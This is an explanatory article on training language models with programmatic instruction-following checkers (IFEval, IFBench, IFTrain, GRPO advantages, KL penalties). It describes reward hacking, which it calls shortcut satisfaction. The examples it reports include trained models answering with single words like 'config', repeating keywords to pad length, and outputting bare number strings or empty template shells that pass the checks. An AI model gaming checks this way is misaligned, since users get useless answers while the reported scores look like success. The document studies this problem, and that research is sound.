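# Shortcut satisfaction and quality loss when language models are trained on code-checked constraints

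## How code checks on a response become a training reward

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the form the user asks for. Many messages to a chatbot combine a task with a requirement on the form of the answer, such as "summarise this article in under 100 words" or "write a product description and use the brand name three times". The quality of the summary is a matter of judgement, but a short program can check whether it has fewer than 100 words. Since 2024, developers of open language models have used such programs as a source of reward in training. The model writes a response, the program checks its form, and training makes passing responses more likely. A response can pass without answering the task at all, so it matters what these programs check and how training uses the results.

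### Request, constraint and checker

Take the prompt "Explain why bread rises. Include exactly five numbers in the response." The first sentence is the request, the task the user wants done. The second is a constraint, a requirement on the response that a program can test. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write the request as x, the constraint as c and the response as y. A checker (papers also call it a verifier) is the program that returns 1 if y meets c and 0 if it does not. A simple one for the bread prompt might look like this:

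```
check_numbers(response, n):
    numbers = every unbroken run of digits in response
    if count(numbers) == n:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The function's only inputs are the response text and the number five, so it has no access to the request. It counts the digits in the text, and nothing else in the text affects the result. A clear account of yeast and carbon dioxide gets 0 if it contains six numbers.

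The sketch also counts "37.5" as two numbers and doesn't count the word "five" as a number. Real checkers handle more cases, but some edge cases always remain. A few constraints do require checking the response against the request, such as an instruction to repeat the request word for word before answering, but the program still only compares one string of characters with another.

### IFEval, IFBench and IFTrain

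*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark IFEval, the best-known collection of such checks. It has 25 types of constraint, including ones on keywords, length and format (a title in double angular brackets, valid JSON, no commas anywhere). To build its 541 prompts, the team added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base task and used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. The model then rephrased the remaining prompts, and the team edited each one by hand.

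Zhou and colleagues score responses in two ways. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response as written, which can be harsh. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks for bold type break the match. Loose scoring therefore also checks copies of the response with the bold and italic marks, the first line, or the last line removed. Every combination of these changes, plus the original, makes eight versions, and the response passes if any of them does. This causes some false passes, because a response over its word limit can pass once the script deletes a line.

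The pass rate also depends on what is counted. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with every constraint met, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.37% on loose instruction-level accuracy for the same set of responses, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

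By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they built IFBench, which tests models on 58 new types with 300 prompts. The requests in these prompts come mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the team used only conversations that the public release had left out. A human annotator checked that each constraint suited its request.

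Many of IFBench's constraints are harder than anything in IFEval: use only words whose length is a prime number, keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, or repeat no word more than a set number of times. In the group labeled "custom", the request and constraint are a single instruction (count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7), so the division into x and c does not apply there. IFBench keeps the strict and loose scores, and Yoon and colleagues report the loose prompt-level score.

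IFTrain is a set of 29 constraint types for training, separate from those in both benchmarks. One requires the model to put every word in square brackets, and another requires it to use no word twice. To make training prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues drew requests at random from an existing instruction dataset and appended constraints from IFTrain and IFEval. They used a list of conflicting pairs to exclude impossible combinations. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The public version that Yoon and colleagues trained on has 95,373, each with one to five constraints.

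That training mix includes the IFEval constraint types but not the IFBench types, so a high IFEval score after training shows that the model can follow types of constraint it has practised.

### Several checkers, one number

Each constraint in a prompt needs its own checker, but reinforcement learning uses a single reward for each response. Published recipes combine the checkers' results in one of three ways.

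Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum. Each checker's result is multiplied by a weight and a further multiplier, and the products add up to the reward, so a developer can make one constraint count for more than another. Yoon and colleagues take the fraction satisfied:

reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where vᵢ is the 0 or 1 from the i-th checker. *ImpRIF* (2026), a paper on instructions with complicated logical structure, has the same formula for its single-turn prompts. The all-or-nothing rule is older. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave a fixed reward of 10 to a response that their check found correct and 0 to any other. With several constraints, that rule requires the response to meet every one of them.

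If a response meets two of three constraints and all weights are 1, the weighted sum is 2, the fraction of constraints met is 0.67, and the all-or-nothing reward is 0.

Training and evaluation can use different scoring rules. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that earned partial credit during training, while the evaluation gave credit only when a response satisfied every constraint in the prompt. Under these rules, a model can increase its reward by meeting two of three constraints instead of one, with no change in its benchmark score.

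### Where the checks come in training

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example responses. Preference tuning follows, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and learns from a reward. Lambert and colleagues followed this order with Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

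Ai2's *Tülu 3* announcement describes using a judge, a language model prompted to rate text, to decide which response in a pair is better. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on each of helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and the team drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

Researchers also use judges to measure results. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate, from 1 to 10, how well a response answers the prompt with the constraint removed. In research on constraint training, "response quality" usually means this kind of rating.

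A reward model is normally a language model trained on human or AI preferences to give any response a single quality score, without written criteria at the time of scoring. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method for training chatbots, uses that score as the reward. Lambert and colleagues kept the method's objective but replaced the reward model with a program that checks responses. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of their 29,946 training prompts, 14,973 carried constraints, and the others were mathematics problems with known answers. Pyatkin and colleagues call the version for constraints IF-RLVR.

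Teams like checkers because they cost almost nothing to run and always return the same result for the same text, which is hard to get from human raters or from judges. Checkers also return a usable result at any difficulty. Preference pairs are harder to build from very easy or very hard prompts, since Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models they sampled passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones.

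### One step of GRPO

Lambert and colleagues trained with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Most later work on constraints uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO does without the second network. It compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, and one step goes like this:

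1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current model. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16 per prompt in their main runs, and the DeepSeekMath team used 64.
2. Score each response. In IF-RLVR this means running the checkers and combining their results.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
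5. Update the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of the i-th response and r stands for all the rewards in the group. When the reward comes at the end of the response, as it does here, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that response gets the same advantage. The algorithm has no information about which words made the checker return 1. A further device, clipping, removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update.

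Now take a group of eight responses to the bread prompt, three of which contain exactly five numbers. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each passing response gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29. Each failing response gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. (Dividing by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives these figures. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, points out that the convention varies, and dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

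The same arithmetic for other numbers of passes gives:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When only one response passes a hard constraint, it gets about seven times the advantage of each passing response on an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method. When nearly all responses to a prompt succeed, or nearly all fail, their rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. Some recipes leave out the division. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a later family of open models from Ai2, trained with 30,186 constraint prompts in one reinforcement learning run and 38,000 in another. Its recipe uses only the difference from the mean,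 so if three of eight responses passed, each pass would get +0.625 and each failure −0.375.

The first and last rows show the limits of the claim "works at any difficulty". If every response in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing older samples, notes this problem for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. The Instella-MoE team discards such groups. The problem can occur even when the checker's verdicts are correct, as with a constraint the model never meets.

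Partial credit can provide a training signal when all-or-nothing scoring provides none. For example, if a prompt has three constraints, four of its eight responses might meet one constraint and the other four might meet two. Under all-or-nothing scoring, all eight get a reward of 0, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the fraction of constraints met, the responses get 0.33 or 0.67, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1. An equally weighted sum gives the same advantages, because it differs from the fraction only by a constant factor, which dividing by the standard deviation cancels. Without that division, the factor remains, and prompts with more constraints can produce larger updates under a sum.

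### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Nothing in the advantage formula refers to how the model wrote before. To stop it from drifting without limit, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for a model under this kind of training). They then charge a cost for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to text and grows as they diverge. A coefficient, beta, sets the price. In the objective that Lambert and colleagues give, the model maximises

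reward − beta × KL

GRPO puts the penalty for diverging from the reference policy in the training loss instead of the reward, so the penalty doesn't change the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current model. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, q is 0.1 and the estimate is about 1.40. Multiplying by the paper's beta of 0.04 gives a penalty of about 0.056.

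Yoon and colleagues set beta to 0.001 for their main constraint-training runs. At that setting, the penalty for the same tenfold shift is 0.0014, which is tiny compared with an advantage of +1.29. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the KL penalty by setting beta to 0 when they started from base models, which had not been through SFT or DPO.

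## What a shortcut is and the forms it takes

One IFBench prompt asks for definitions of four musical terms (preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads) in a list that uses "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Yoon and colleagues print three responses to it. Before constraint training, the model defined each term in a sentence but left out the "!?!?". This response failed the check, and the judge rated it 5 out of 10. After training on the constraint reward, the model's whole response was "!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads", which passed the check but was rated 1. A model trained with a modified reward put "!?!?" before each term and defined it. Its response passed and was rated 6.

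These responses fill three cells of the table below. The fourth entry is invented.

| | Request answered | Request not answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraint met** | Four definitions, each after "!?!?" | Four terms, each after "!?!?", with no definitions |
| **Constraint not met** | Four definitions without "!?!?" | "These are all musical terms." |

The checker distinguishes between the rows, and it returns 1 for both responses in the top row. A judge that rates each response against the request alone distinguishes between the columns.

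Shortcut satisfaction falls in the top right cell. It means passing the checker while giving up more of the answer to the request than the constraint requires. Some constraints rule out a full answer, and then a thin response may be the best one that passes. To show that a response is a shortcut, it is enough to find one other response that passes the same checker and answers the request better. For the musical terms, the model with the modified reward produced such a response.

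A response can partly answer a request, so the line between the columns is not sharp. In another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. A constraint-trained Qwen3-1.7B (a small open model) wrote one sentence defining the term and another saying that every sentence ends with an emoji. The judge gave it 2 out of 10. Before that training, the same model also explained that time slows, lengths contract and the speed of light is a limit, and it scored 5. The trained model's response partly answers the request, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on how much more the model could have said.

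### Relation to reward hacking

Shortcut satisfaction is closely related to the wider problem of reward hacking. Yoon and colleagues write that reward hacking occurs when "optimizing a proxy reward leads to behavior that diverges from the ...". They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, among others. In constraint training, the proxy is the constraint reward, and the intended objective is a response that answers the request within the constraint.

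Reward hacking results from optimisation, so showing it normally requires comparing a model before and after training. Shortcut satisfaction is a property of a single response, so a reader can recognise it without knowing how the developer trained the model. Neither term implies that the model plans to cheat. A model that produces "!?!? preludes" may have become more likely to write short lists.

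The literature uses several names for the same thing. Pyatkin and colleagues call it over-optimization when models "over-prioritize the constraint". *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes verification shortcuts, where a model gets the reward without doing what the user meant.

### Faulty checkers

A checker is faulty if it returns 1 for a response that breaks the stated constraint. Loose scoring, for example, sometimes passes responses that break a word limit. A developer can fix such a fault by correcting the program.

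Correcting the program doesn't remove a shortcut. The earlier prompt asked why bread rises and required exactly five numbers in the response. Any program that checks this requirement correctly has to pass "0 1 2 3 4", which contains exactly five numbers but is useless as an answer.

Whether a response is a shortcut or a violation that the checker missed sometimes depends on how one reads the constraint. Guo and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write a blog post title and wrap it in double angle brackets, like "<<title>>". A program that looks for paired brackets would pass the response "<<title>>". If the constraint is only to use double angle brackets, the program is correct and the response is a shortcut. If the constraint is to put a title inside the brackets, the placeholder violates it and the checker is too weak. A pattern match could exclude the exact word "title",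 but it couldn't separate good titles from responses like "<<blog post>>".

A fault and a shortcut can also occur together. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, with a reward of 1.0 if a response met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The paper includes some of the model's responses to held-out prompts. For one prompt, the task is to count the non-negative integer solutions of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 20, first with no restrictions and then under two sets of restrictions. The response must also include quotes nested at least three levels deep, alternating between double and single marks. The model wrote a long run of numbers and quotation marks in which the numbers rise to 427. It received the full reward of 1.0, although the answer to the first part is 1,771.

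A reader probably wouldn't accept that string as nested quotation, so the checker may have been too loose. Goldstein and colleagues present the case as reward hacking and do not examine the checker. Even a stricter checker would pass a meaningless string with correctly nested marks, such as "a 'b "c" d' e". An honest response could put the answers inside a small story: The teacher wrote, "Ana asked me, 'Is "1,771" right for part (a)?' and it is." It would then give 84 and 530 for the other two parts.

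### Conflicts between request and constraint

Some constraints require the model not to answer the request. IFBench includes "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and IFTrain includes instructions to repeat the request without answering it. A response that obeys such a constraint isn't a shortcut, because the constraint rules out an answer, though a judge that sees the request but not the constraint would probably rate the response low.

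Other conflicts arise by accident when developers append constraints to requests at random. Pyatkin and colleagues list pairs of constraints that conflict with each other, such as two incompatible word counts, but the list does not cover constraints that conflict with the request itself. For IFBench, they checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not fulfil both the request and the constraint. They describe no such check for the training prompts.

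Guo and colleagues filtered their training instructions automatically. They sampled eight responses to each instruction from a 32-billion-parameter model and kept the instruction only if one to four responses passed. After five rounds of adding constraints and testing again, they had 7,324 suitable instructions and another 10,772 on which every response had failed. The filter removes contradictory constraints along with instructions that were merely too hard for that model. It could still miss a constraint that conflicts with the request, because a response that ignores the request may pass the checks.

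A conflict is also harder to establish than a shortcut. One good response that passes the check proves that the constraint left room for a good answer. Proving a conflict requires ruling out every possible good response, and a model's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

### Short answers that are right

Users often want very little text. One IFBench constraint requires the model to choose from a list of options without explanation, so a single word can be a complete answer. A complete answer to the IFBench prompt for multiples of 7 between 10 and 50 is only six numbers.

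A shortcut cannot be defined by its length. "Yes" is a full answer to a yes-or-no question when the user didn't ask for an explanation, but it's a poor answer to a request to explain why the sky is blue. A shortcut can also be very long when the prompt sets a minimum word count.

### Two hard cases

Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the tension between request and constraint with a prompt for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A normal recipe repeats words all the time ("the", "and", "mascarpone"), so the constraint has a real cost. But it doesn't make a recipe impossible:

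"Whisk four egg yolks with sugar until pale. Fold in mascarpone, then whipped cream. Dip ladyfingers briefly into cold espresso. Layer biscuits and filling twice. Chill overnight; dust cocoa before serving."

Those 31 words are all different, and a cook could follow them, though most of the quantities are missing. Some could be added, but "grams" can appear only once, so a full list of weights would need awkward changes of unit. The constraint causes the terse style and some of the missing detail. The one-word response "Tiramisu" would pass the same checker but would also leave out the ingredients and the method, even though the 31-word version shows that both can be included. A response should therefore be compared with the best one that meets the constraint, because even the 31-word version would look like a failure next to an ordinary recipe.

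Their other example is harder. The request is for a one-sentence summary of a text, and each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Pyatkin and colleagues say that the best summary would probably not have this form, and that a model should do the task as well as it can within the constraint. How well that works depends on the text. For a news story about a crane failure at a port, this sentence would do:

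"A broken crane delayed eight ferries, grounding holidaymakers in July."

The words' first letters run from A to J, and the sentence is a fair summary if the story contains those facts. If only seven ferries were late, "eight" would satisfy the alphabet rule but misreport the story. "Evening ferries" might work instead. For a paper on protein folding, there may be no accurate sentence that follows the rule, or none that anyone would find in a reasonable time.

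With this prompt, "Apples become cider" is a shortcut for the crane story, because a real summary can meet the constraint. It may not be a shortcut for the protein paper under the definition, since it's unclear whether any summary of that paper can. It would still be a bad response, because even a strained sentence about proteins would tell the user more. In practice, the useful test is whether the model kept as much of the answer as the constraint allowed.

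### Which should win

Pyatkin and colleagues report that when the task and the constraint truly conflict, many models put the task first, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to put the constraint first. They discuss this in terms of an "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of which instructions take priority. Earlier work used such rankings for conflicts between a developer's and a user's instructions, but the idea could also apply to the parts of one user's message.

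They also compared four existing models on IFBench, correlating each model's accuracy on the constraints with a judge's ratings of its responses. The correlation was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they took as a sign that the Qwen model focuses on constraints and neglects the request. That is plausible, but a model that balances the two well could also show a negative correlation. If meeting a constraint unavoidably makes a response worse, even the best response that meets it will be rated lower than one that ignores it.

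The case for putting the constraint first is that the user stated it explicitly and some uses of the response depend on it. If a program will read the response as JSON, it can't parse good prose in the wrong format. Someone who asks for a recipe with no repeated word is probably playing a word game, so a normal recipe wouldn't give them what they want.

Pyatkin and colleagues describe constraints as something a user adds "to craft a more useful answer". On that view, the task comes first, and it makes little sense to meet a constraint by giving no answer. If a user asks for a 100-word summary, one that runs to 104 words is usually more useful than an empty one.

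Published training methods differ in how much priority they give the constraint. A reward computed only from checkers gives it complete priority. Pyatkin and colleagues propose balancing the constraint reward with a score for general quality. Guo and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the response both meets the constraints and fulfils the user's intent, and 0 otherwise. When the constraints and the intent truly conflict, every response earns 0, so GRPO gets no training signal. Goldstein and colleagues turn parts of the task into further requirements, such as a topic that a section has to cover, and a response can earn partial credit for meeting some of them.

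A fixed ranking seems too crude to apply to every prompt, since the JSON example and the 100-word summary support opposite rankings. A model could also tell the user that the two instructions conflict, but if the reward depends only on the constraint, the model gets no reward for this unless the explanation happens to meet the constraint.

This disagreement does not apply to shortcuts. In the musical example, the model could have followed both instructions, so its bare list is a failure regardless of which instruction should take priority.

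### Minimum counts: stuffing and padding

The form a shortcut takes depends on what the checker counts. With an "at least" constraint, a passing response still passes no matter how much text the model adds, so the model can meet the constraint by repeating whatever the checker counts.

Pyatkin and colleagues show what this looks like with a word problem about a flower shop. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan cut in price sells another 25 pots. The user asks which cut gives the highest daily profit, and how high that profit is. The prompt then adds four constraints:

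- use the word "interview" at least 5 times
- write at least 972 words
- include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
- highlight at least 6 sections in markdown

The response repeats the bold words "call implement physical shoulder interview interview" 162 times, for a total of 972 words. One cycle contains all four keywords and six bold items, which is enough if the checker accepts each bold word as a highlighted section. By the third cycle, "interview" has appeared six times. The response never mentions flowers or a price.

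The printed transcript breaks off mid-word and doesn't include the checkers' results, so it's unclear whether the model reached 972 words. Falling short may not have mattered much, because the paper's reward is a weighted sum, and a response that misses the length requirement still earns the rewards for the other three constraints.

An honest response starts with the daily profit after a price cut of x yuan, which is (40 − x)(20 + 25x). This is highest at x = 19.6, where the profit is 10,404 yuan. The rest of the 972 words could show the algebra, compare nearby prices, and suggest that the owner call suppliers, interview customers and decide who will do the extra work. Much of this would be padding, which results from the prompt requiring more words than the problem needs. Leaving out the answer is a shortcut, since the solution takes only two lines.

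Other minimums have similar loopholes. Some IFBench constraints require a minimum number of person names, pronouns or different words, which a model could meet with a plain list. Requiring a minimum number of different words prevents the flower-shop loop, but the list can still be unrelated to the request. Guo and colleagues observed the crudest version, in which a model meets a count with text like "p p p".

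### Maximum counts and bans on repetition: truncation

"At most" constraints allow the opposite change. A response that passes will still pass after the model deletes words from it, even if only one word is left.

In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a user pastes a Python function and asks what it does, with the constraint that no word may appear more than five times. The function takes another function, looks up its parameters and builds a configuration class from them. After training on the constraint reward, the model answered "config". The checker compares the count of the most frequent word with five, so a one-word response passes with a count of 1. The judge rated the response 1 out of 10.

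This is the clearest shortcut of the set, because the model didn't need to cut anything. Before constraint training, it explained the function in three sentences and 42 words, repeated no word more than five times, and passed with a rating of 7. The model with the modified reward also passed with a 7. A limit of five is loose enough for a short explanation in ordinary English, so meeting the constraint here required almost no loss of quality.

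Goldstein and colleagues report a similar response to a creative task. The prompt asks for a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution, the 1911–1912 uprising that ended China's Qing dynasty, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and got the full reward, for the same reason as "config".

The constraint is much more demanding for a chapter than for a code explanation. "The" makes up roughly one word in 20 in ordinary English, so four uses are enough for about 80 words of normal prose. After that, the writer has to avoid "the", and soon "and", "of" and "to" as well. A long chapter would read strangely, but a short one could open with "A derailment near Zhengzhou killed Yuan Shikai, and the Qing court lost its only capable negotiator." A few more sentences like that would make a compressed chapter with a plot. The limit explains why an honest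 response would be short and a little stiff, but not why the actual response has no story.

Constraints on every word or sentence also reward brevity. Some IFBench rules require every word to have a prime number of letters, or every sentence to end with an emoji. Each added word or sentence is another chance to break the rule, so a short response is safest. The two-sentence explanation of relativistic speed fits this pattern, although Yoon and colleagues do not report whether it passed the checker. The model could easily answer that prompt honestly by adding an emoji to each sentence of a normal explanation, without changing what the sentences say.

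### Exact counts: bare tokens

When a constraint requires an exact count, adding or deleting text can turn a pass into a failure, so a model that writes a normal explanation has to keep track of every date and quantity it mentions. It can avoid this by writing only the items that the program counts.

Yoon and colleagues found an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model that they tested as released. Given a request without a constraint, the model wrote a substantive explanation, which three judges rated at 9.33 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the average fell to 2.00. This response passes the checker because it contains five numbers. "No" may be the right answer to the question, but the response no longer explains it. A single response like this doesn't show what caused the shortcut, because the comparison is between two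 prompts, not two stages of training.

For the prompt about bread, an honest response with exactly five numbers could be:

"A dough mixed from 500 g of flour, 7 g of yeast and 325 ml of water roughly doubles in 90 minutes at about 25 °C, because the yeast turns sugars into carbon dioxide and gluten traps the gas."

The numbers are of some use to the reader here because they give the proportions, temperature and time. A writer who doesn't need five numbers could put them in a list of steps instead. Either way, the constraint leaves plenty of room for the explanation.

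The same trick works for constraints on how often a word or letter appears. If the prompt requires the word "river" exactly three times, "river river river" passes. Goldstein and colleagues saw responses like this after 180 training steps, when their model was earning high rewards for writing little more than the words named in the constraints. Ratios have a similar weakness. Two statements and one question about anything satisfy IFBench's 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

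### Layout rules: empty shells

A layout checker looks for marks such as bullet points, brackets, headings or dividers, so a response can pass with no content. In the musical example, the "!?!?" markers make the response a list in the required style, and the program doesn't test whether an item defines anything. A list that did the task would use the same markers but follow each with a term and its definition, for example "!?!? preludes: short pieces that introduce a longer work".

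Guo and colleagues observed four patterns in responses, which were trivial repetition, as in "p p p", and three kinds of empty shell. A model may copy a placeholder such as "<<title>>" or "[name]", fill a list with dummy entries, or reproduce section markers without writing the sections. For the blog post, "<<Why Bread Rises>>" would pass the same bracket check as "<<title>>" and give the user an actual title. Their list omits truncation, so a detector built only on these four patterns could miss "config" and "China".

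The same shortcut could satisfy the IFBench constraint that requires an exact template. The template has the labels "My Answer:", "My Conclusion:" and "Future Outlook:", each followed by a bracketed placeholder. A program that checked only for the labels would pass a copy of the template with nothing filled in.

In longer documents, a model can also write section headings with no text under them, as Goldstein and colleagues saw by step 390 of their IFTrain run. In their own benchmark, where a model writes a document to a given outline, they added a check that every lowest-level section contains at least one paragraph, which stops a model from passing the structural checks with headings alone. The check does not test what the paragraph is about, so they needed separate requirements on content.

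### Several constraints at once

Combining constraints rules out some of these shortcuts. Suppose a prompt requires at least 972 words and also forbids any word from appearing more than five times. The flower-shop loop and "config" both fail. The response needs at least 195 different words, because 194 words used five times each come to only 970. But 195 unrelated words, each written five times, would still pass.

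Adding more checks on form means that fewer texts pass, but those that pass still need not address the request. For example, if a prompt asks why bread rises and the code checks only that the response contains exactly five numbers, an excellent essay on the French Revolution with five numbers in it would get full marks.

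## Why a pass-or-fail constraint reward favours thin answers

Under the constraint reward, "config" earns no more than a three-sentence explanation of the function, because both responses pass. Equal reward alone would give training no reason to replace explanations with single words. To explain why it happens anyway, one needs four claims:

1. All passing responses earn the same reward, however well they answer the request.
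2. Under many constraints, a thin response passes more often than a full one.
3. Each update strengthens the kinds of response that pass more often than the rest of their group.
4. Little else in training keeps response quality where it was.

The claims about the reward and the update follow from formulas given earlier. The argument is more likely to fail in its claims about pass rates and the rest of training, because those depend on the constraints and the training recipe.

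### The same reward for good and empty answers

With one constraint, all responses that meet it earn the same reward by definition. With several, the reward depends on how many constraints a response meets, but still not on how well it answers the request. Under the fraction rule, a good answer that meets four of five constraints earns 0.8, while a string of keywords that meets all five earns 1. Yoon and colleagues describe this gap as a missing term in the reward, namely the likelihood of the response given the request alone.

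Equal reward also means that training cannot restore fuller answers once thin ones dominate. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one careful explanation and seven single words, and all eight pass. Every advantage is zero, so the update does not favour the explanation. If thin and full answers passed equally often, though, the reward would favour neither, and quality would have no systematic reason to fall.

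### Each added word is a chance to fail

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that each word of a response has a 1% chance of breaking the constraint, independently of the other words. A response of n words then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ:

| Length in words | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

If each word has an independent 1% chance of breaking the constraint, a 200-word answer passes 13% of the time. A model can raise that to 82% either by cutting the answer to 20 words or by keeping all 200 and reducing the risk per word to 0.1%. The developer wanted only the second, but the constraint reward is the same for both.

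Shortening answers is probably easier to learn than lowering the risk of breaking the rule with each word. A model can stop sooner just by making the end-of-response token more likely, but to follow a rule such as "use only words with a prime number of letters" more reliably, it has to choose every word by its length while still making sense. Even a small cut, from 200 words to 180, raises the chance of passing from 13.4% to 16.4%.

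Real constraints don't carry an equal and independent risk at each word. A limit of five uses per word is almost impossible to break in the first 20 words and hard to respect after 200. Still, the risk rises with length for any rule that a response can break only by containing something. Of the 13 constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues list in IFBench's "words" group, nine get riskier as the text grows, including the ones on prime lengths, alphabetical order, alternating syllable counts and repeated words. The other four concern particular positions in the text or ask for at least ten palindromes.

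Minimum counts instead reward padding, as in the flower-shop response. Five of the nine constraints in IFBench's "count" group set some kind of minimum.

Truncation and padding have the same cause. In both cases, the text least likely to fail the constraint check is text that doesn't address the request. "Thin" therefore means thin in content, since such a response may be very long.

### From a higher pass rate to a habit

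GRPO turns a difference in pass rates into a difference in training pressure. Take a prompt on which a full answer passes 30% of the time and a bare one passes 95% of the time (again, invented figures). The model samples seven full answers and one bare one. The expected number of passes is 7 × 0.30 + 0.95 = 3.05, so the advantages for three passes out of eight apply, +1.29 for a pass and −0.77 for a failure. The expected advantage of each kind of answer is then:

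full: 0.30 × 1.29 + 0.70 × (−0.77) ≈ −0.15

bare: 0.95 × 1.29 + 0.05 × (−0.77) ≈ +1.19

A full answer that passes gets +1.29, the same as a bare answer that passes. But full answers fail more than twice as often as they pass, and the failures outweigh the passes, so training makes full answers less likely.

The pressure changes as bare answers spread. The table uses the advantages for three, five and seven passes:

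| Answers in the group | Expected passes | Average advantage, full | Average advantage, bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 full, 1 bare | 3.05 | −0.15 | +1.19 |
| 4 full, 4 bare | 5.00 | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| 1 full, 7 bare | 6.95 | −1.74 | +0.23 |

Training mainly rewards the rare bare answer early on, and mainly punishes the rare full answer later, when most of the group is bare and passing. Full answers have the same 30% pass rate in all three rows, but the answers they are compared with pass more often as training proceeds. A model that has settled into bare answers will therefore have trouble moving away from them, since each full answer it tries receives a strong penalty on average.

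The calculation simplifies real responses by treating them as two fixed kinds. A model can also get better at the constraint during training, and if its full answers reached a 95% pass rate, the difference would disappear. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model learns to satisfy the constraint in full answers faster than it learns to write less.

### Harder constraints, larger losses

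If this account is right, quality should fall most on constraints that full answers usually fail. Yoon and colleagues compared four of IFBench's groups (format, count, sentence and words), averaging over five model settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The untrained models did worst on word-level constraints. Training on the constraint reward raised the pass rate most on these constraints, but it also lowered quality most and made responses markedly shorter.

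The starting points differ a great deal between groups. Pyatkin and colleagues report these pass rates for the Tülu 3 8B model before and after constraint training:

| IFBench group | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 7.8 |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 29.1 |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% | 23.4 |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 41.1 |

When full answers pass only 7% of the time, almost any shorter or simpler kind of response that passes more often will score higher on average than the rest of its group.

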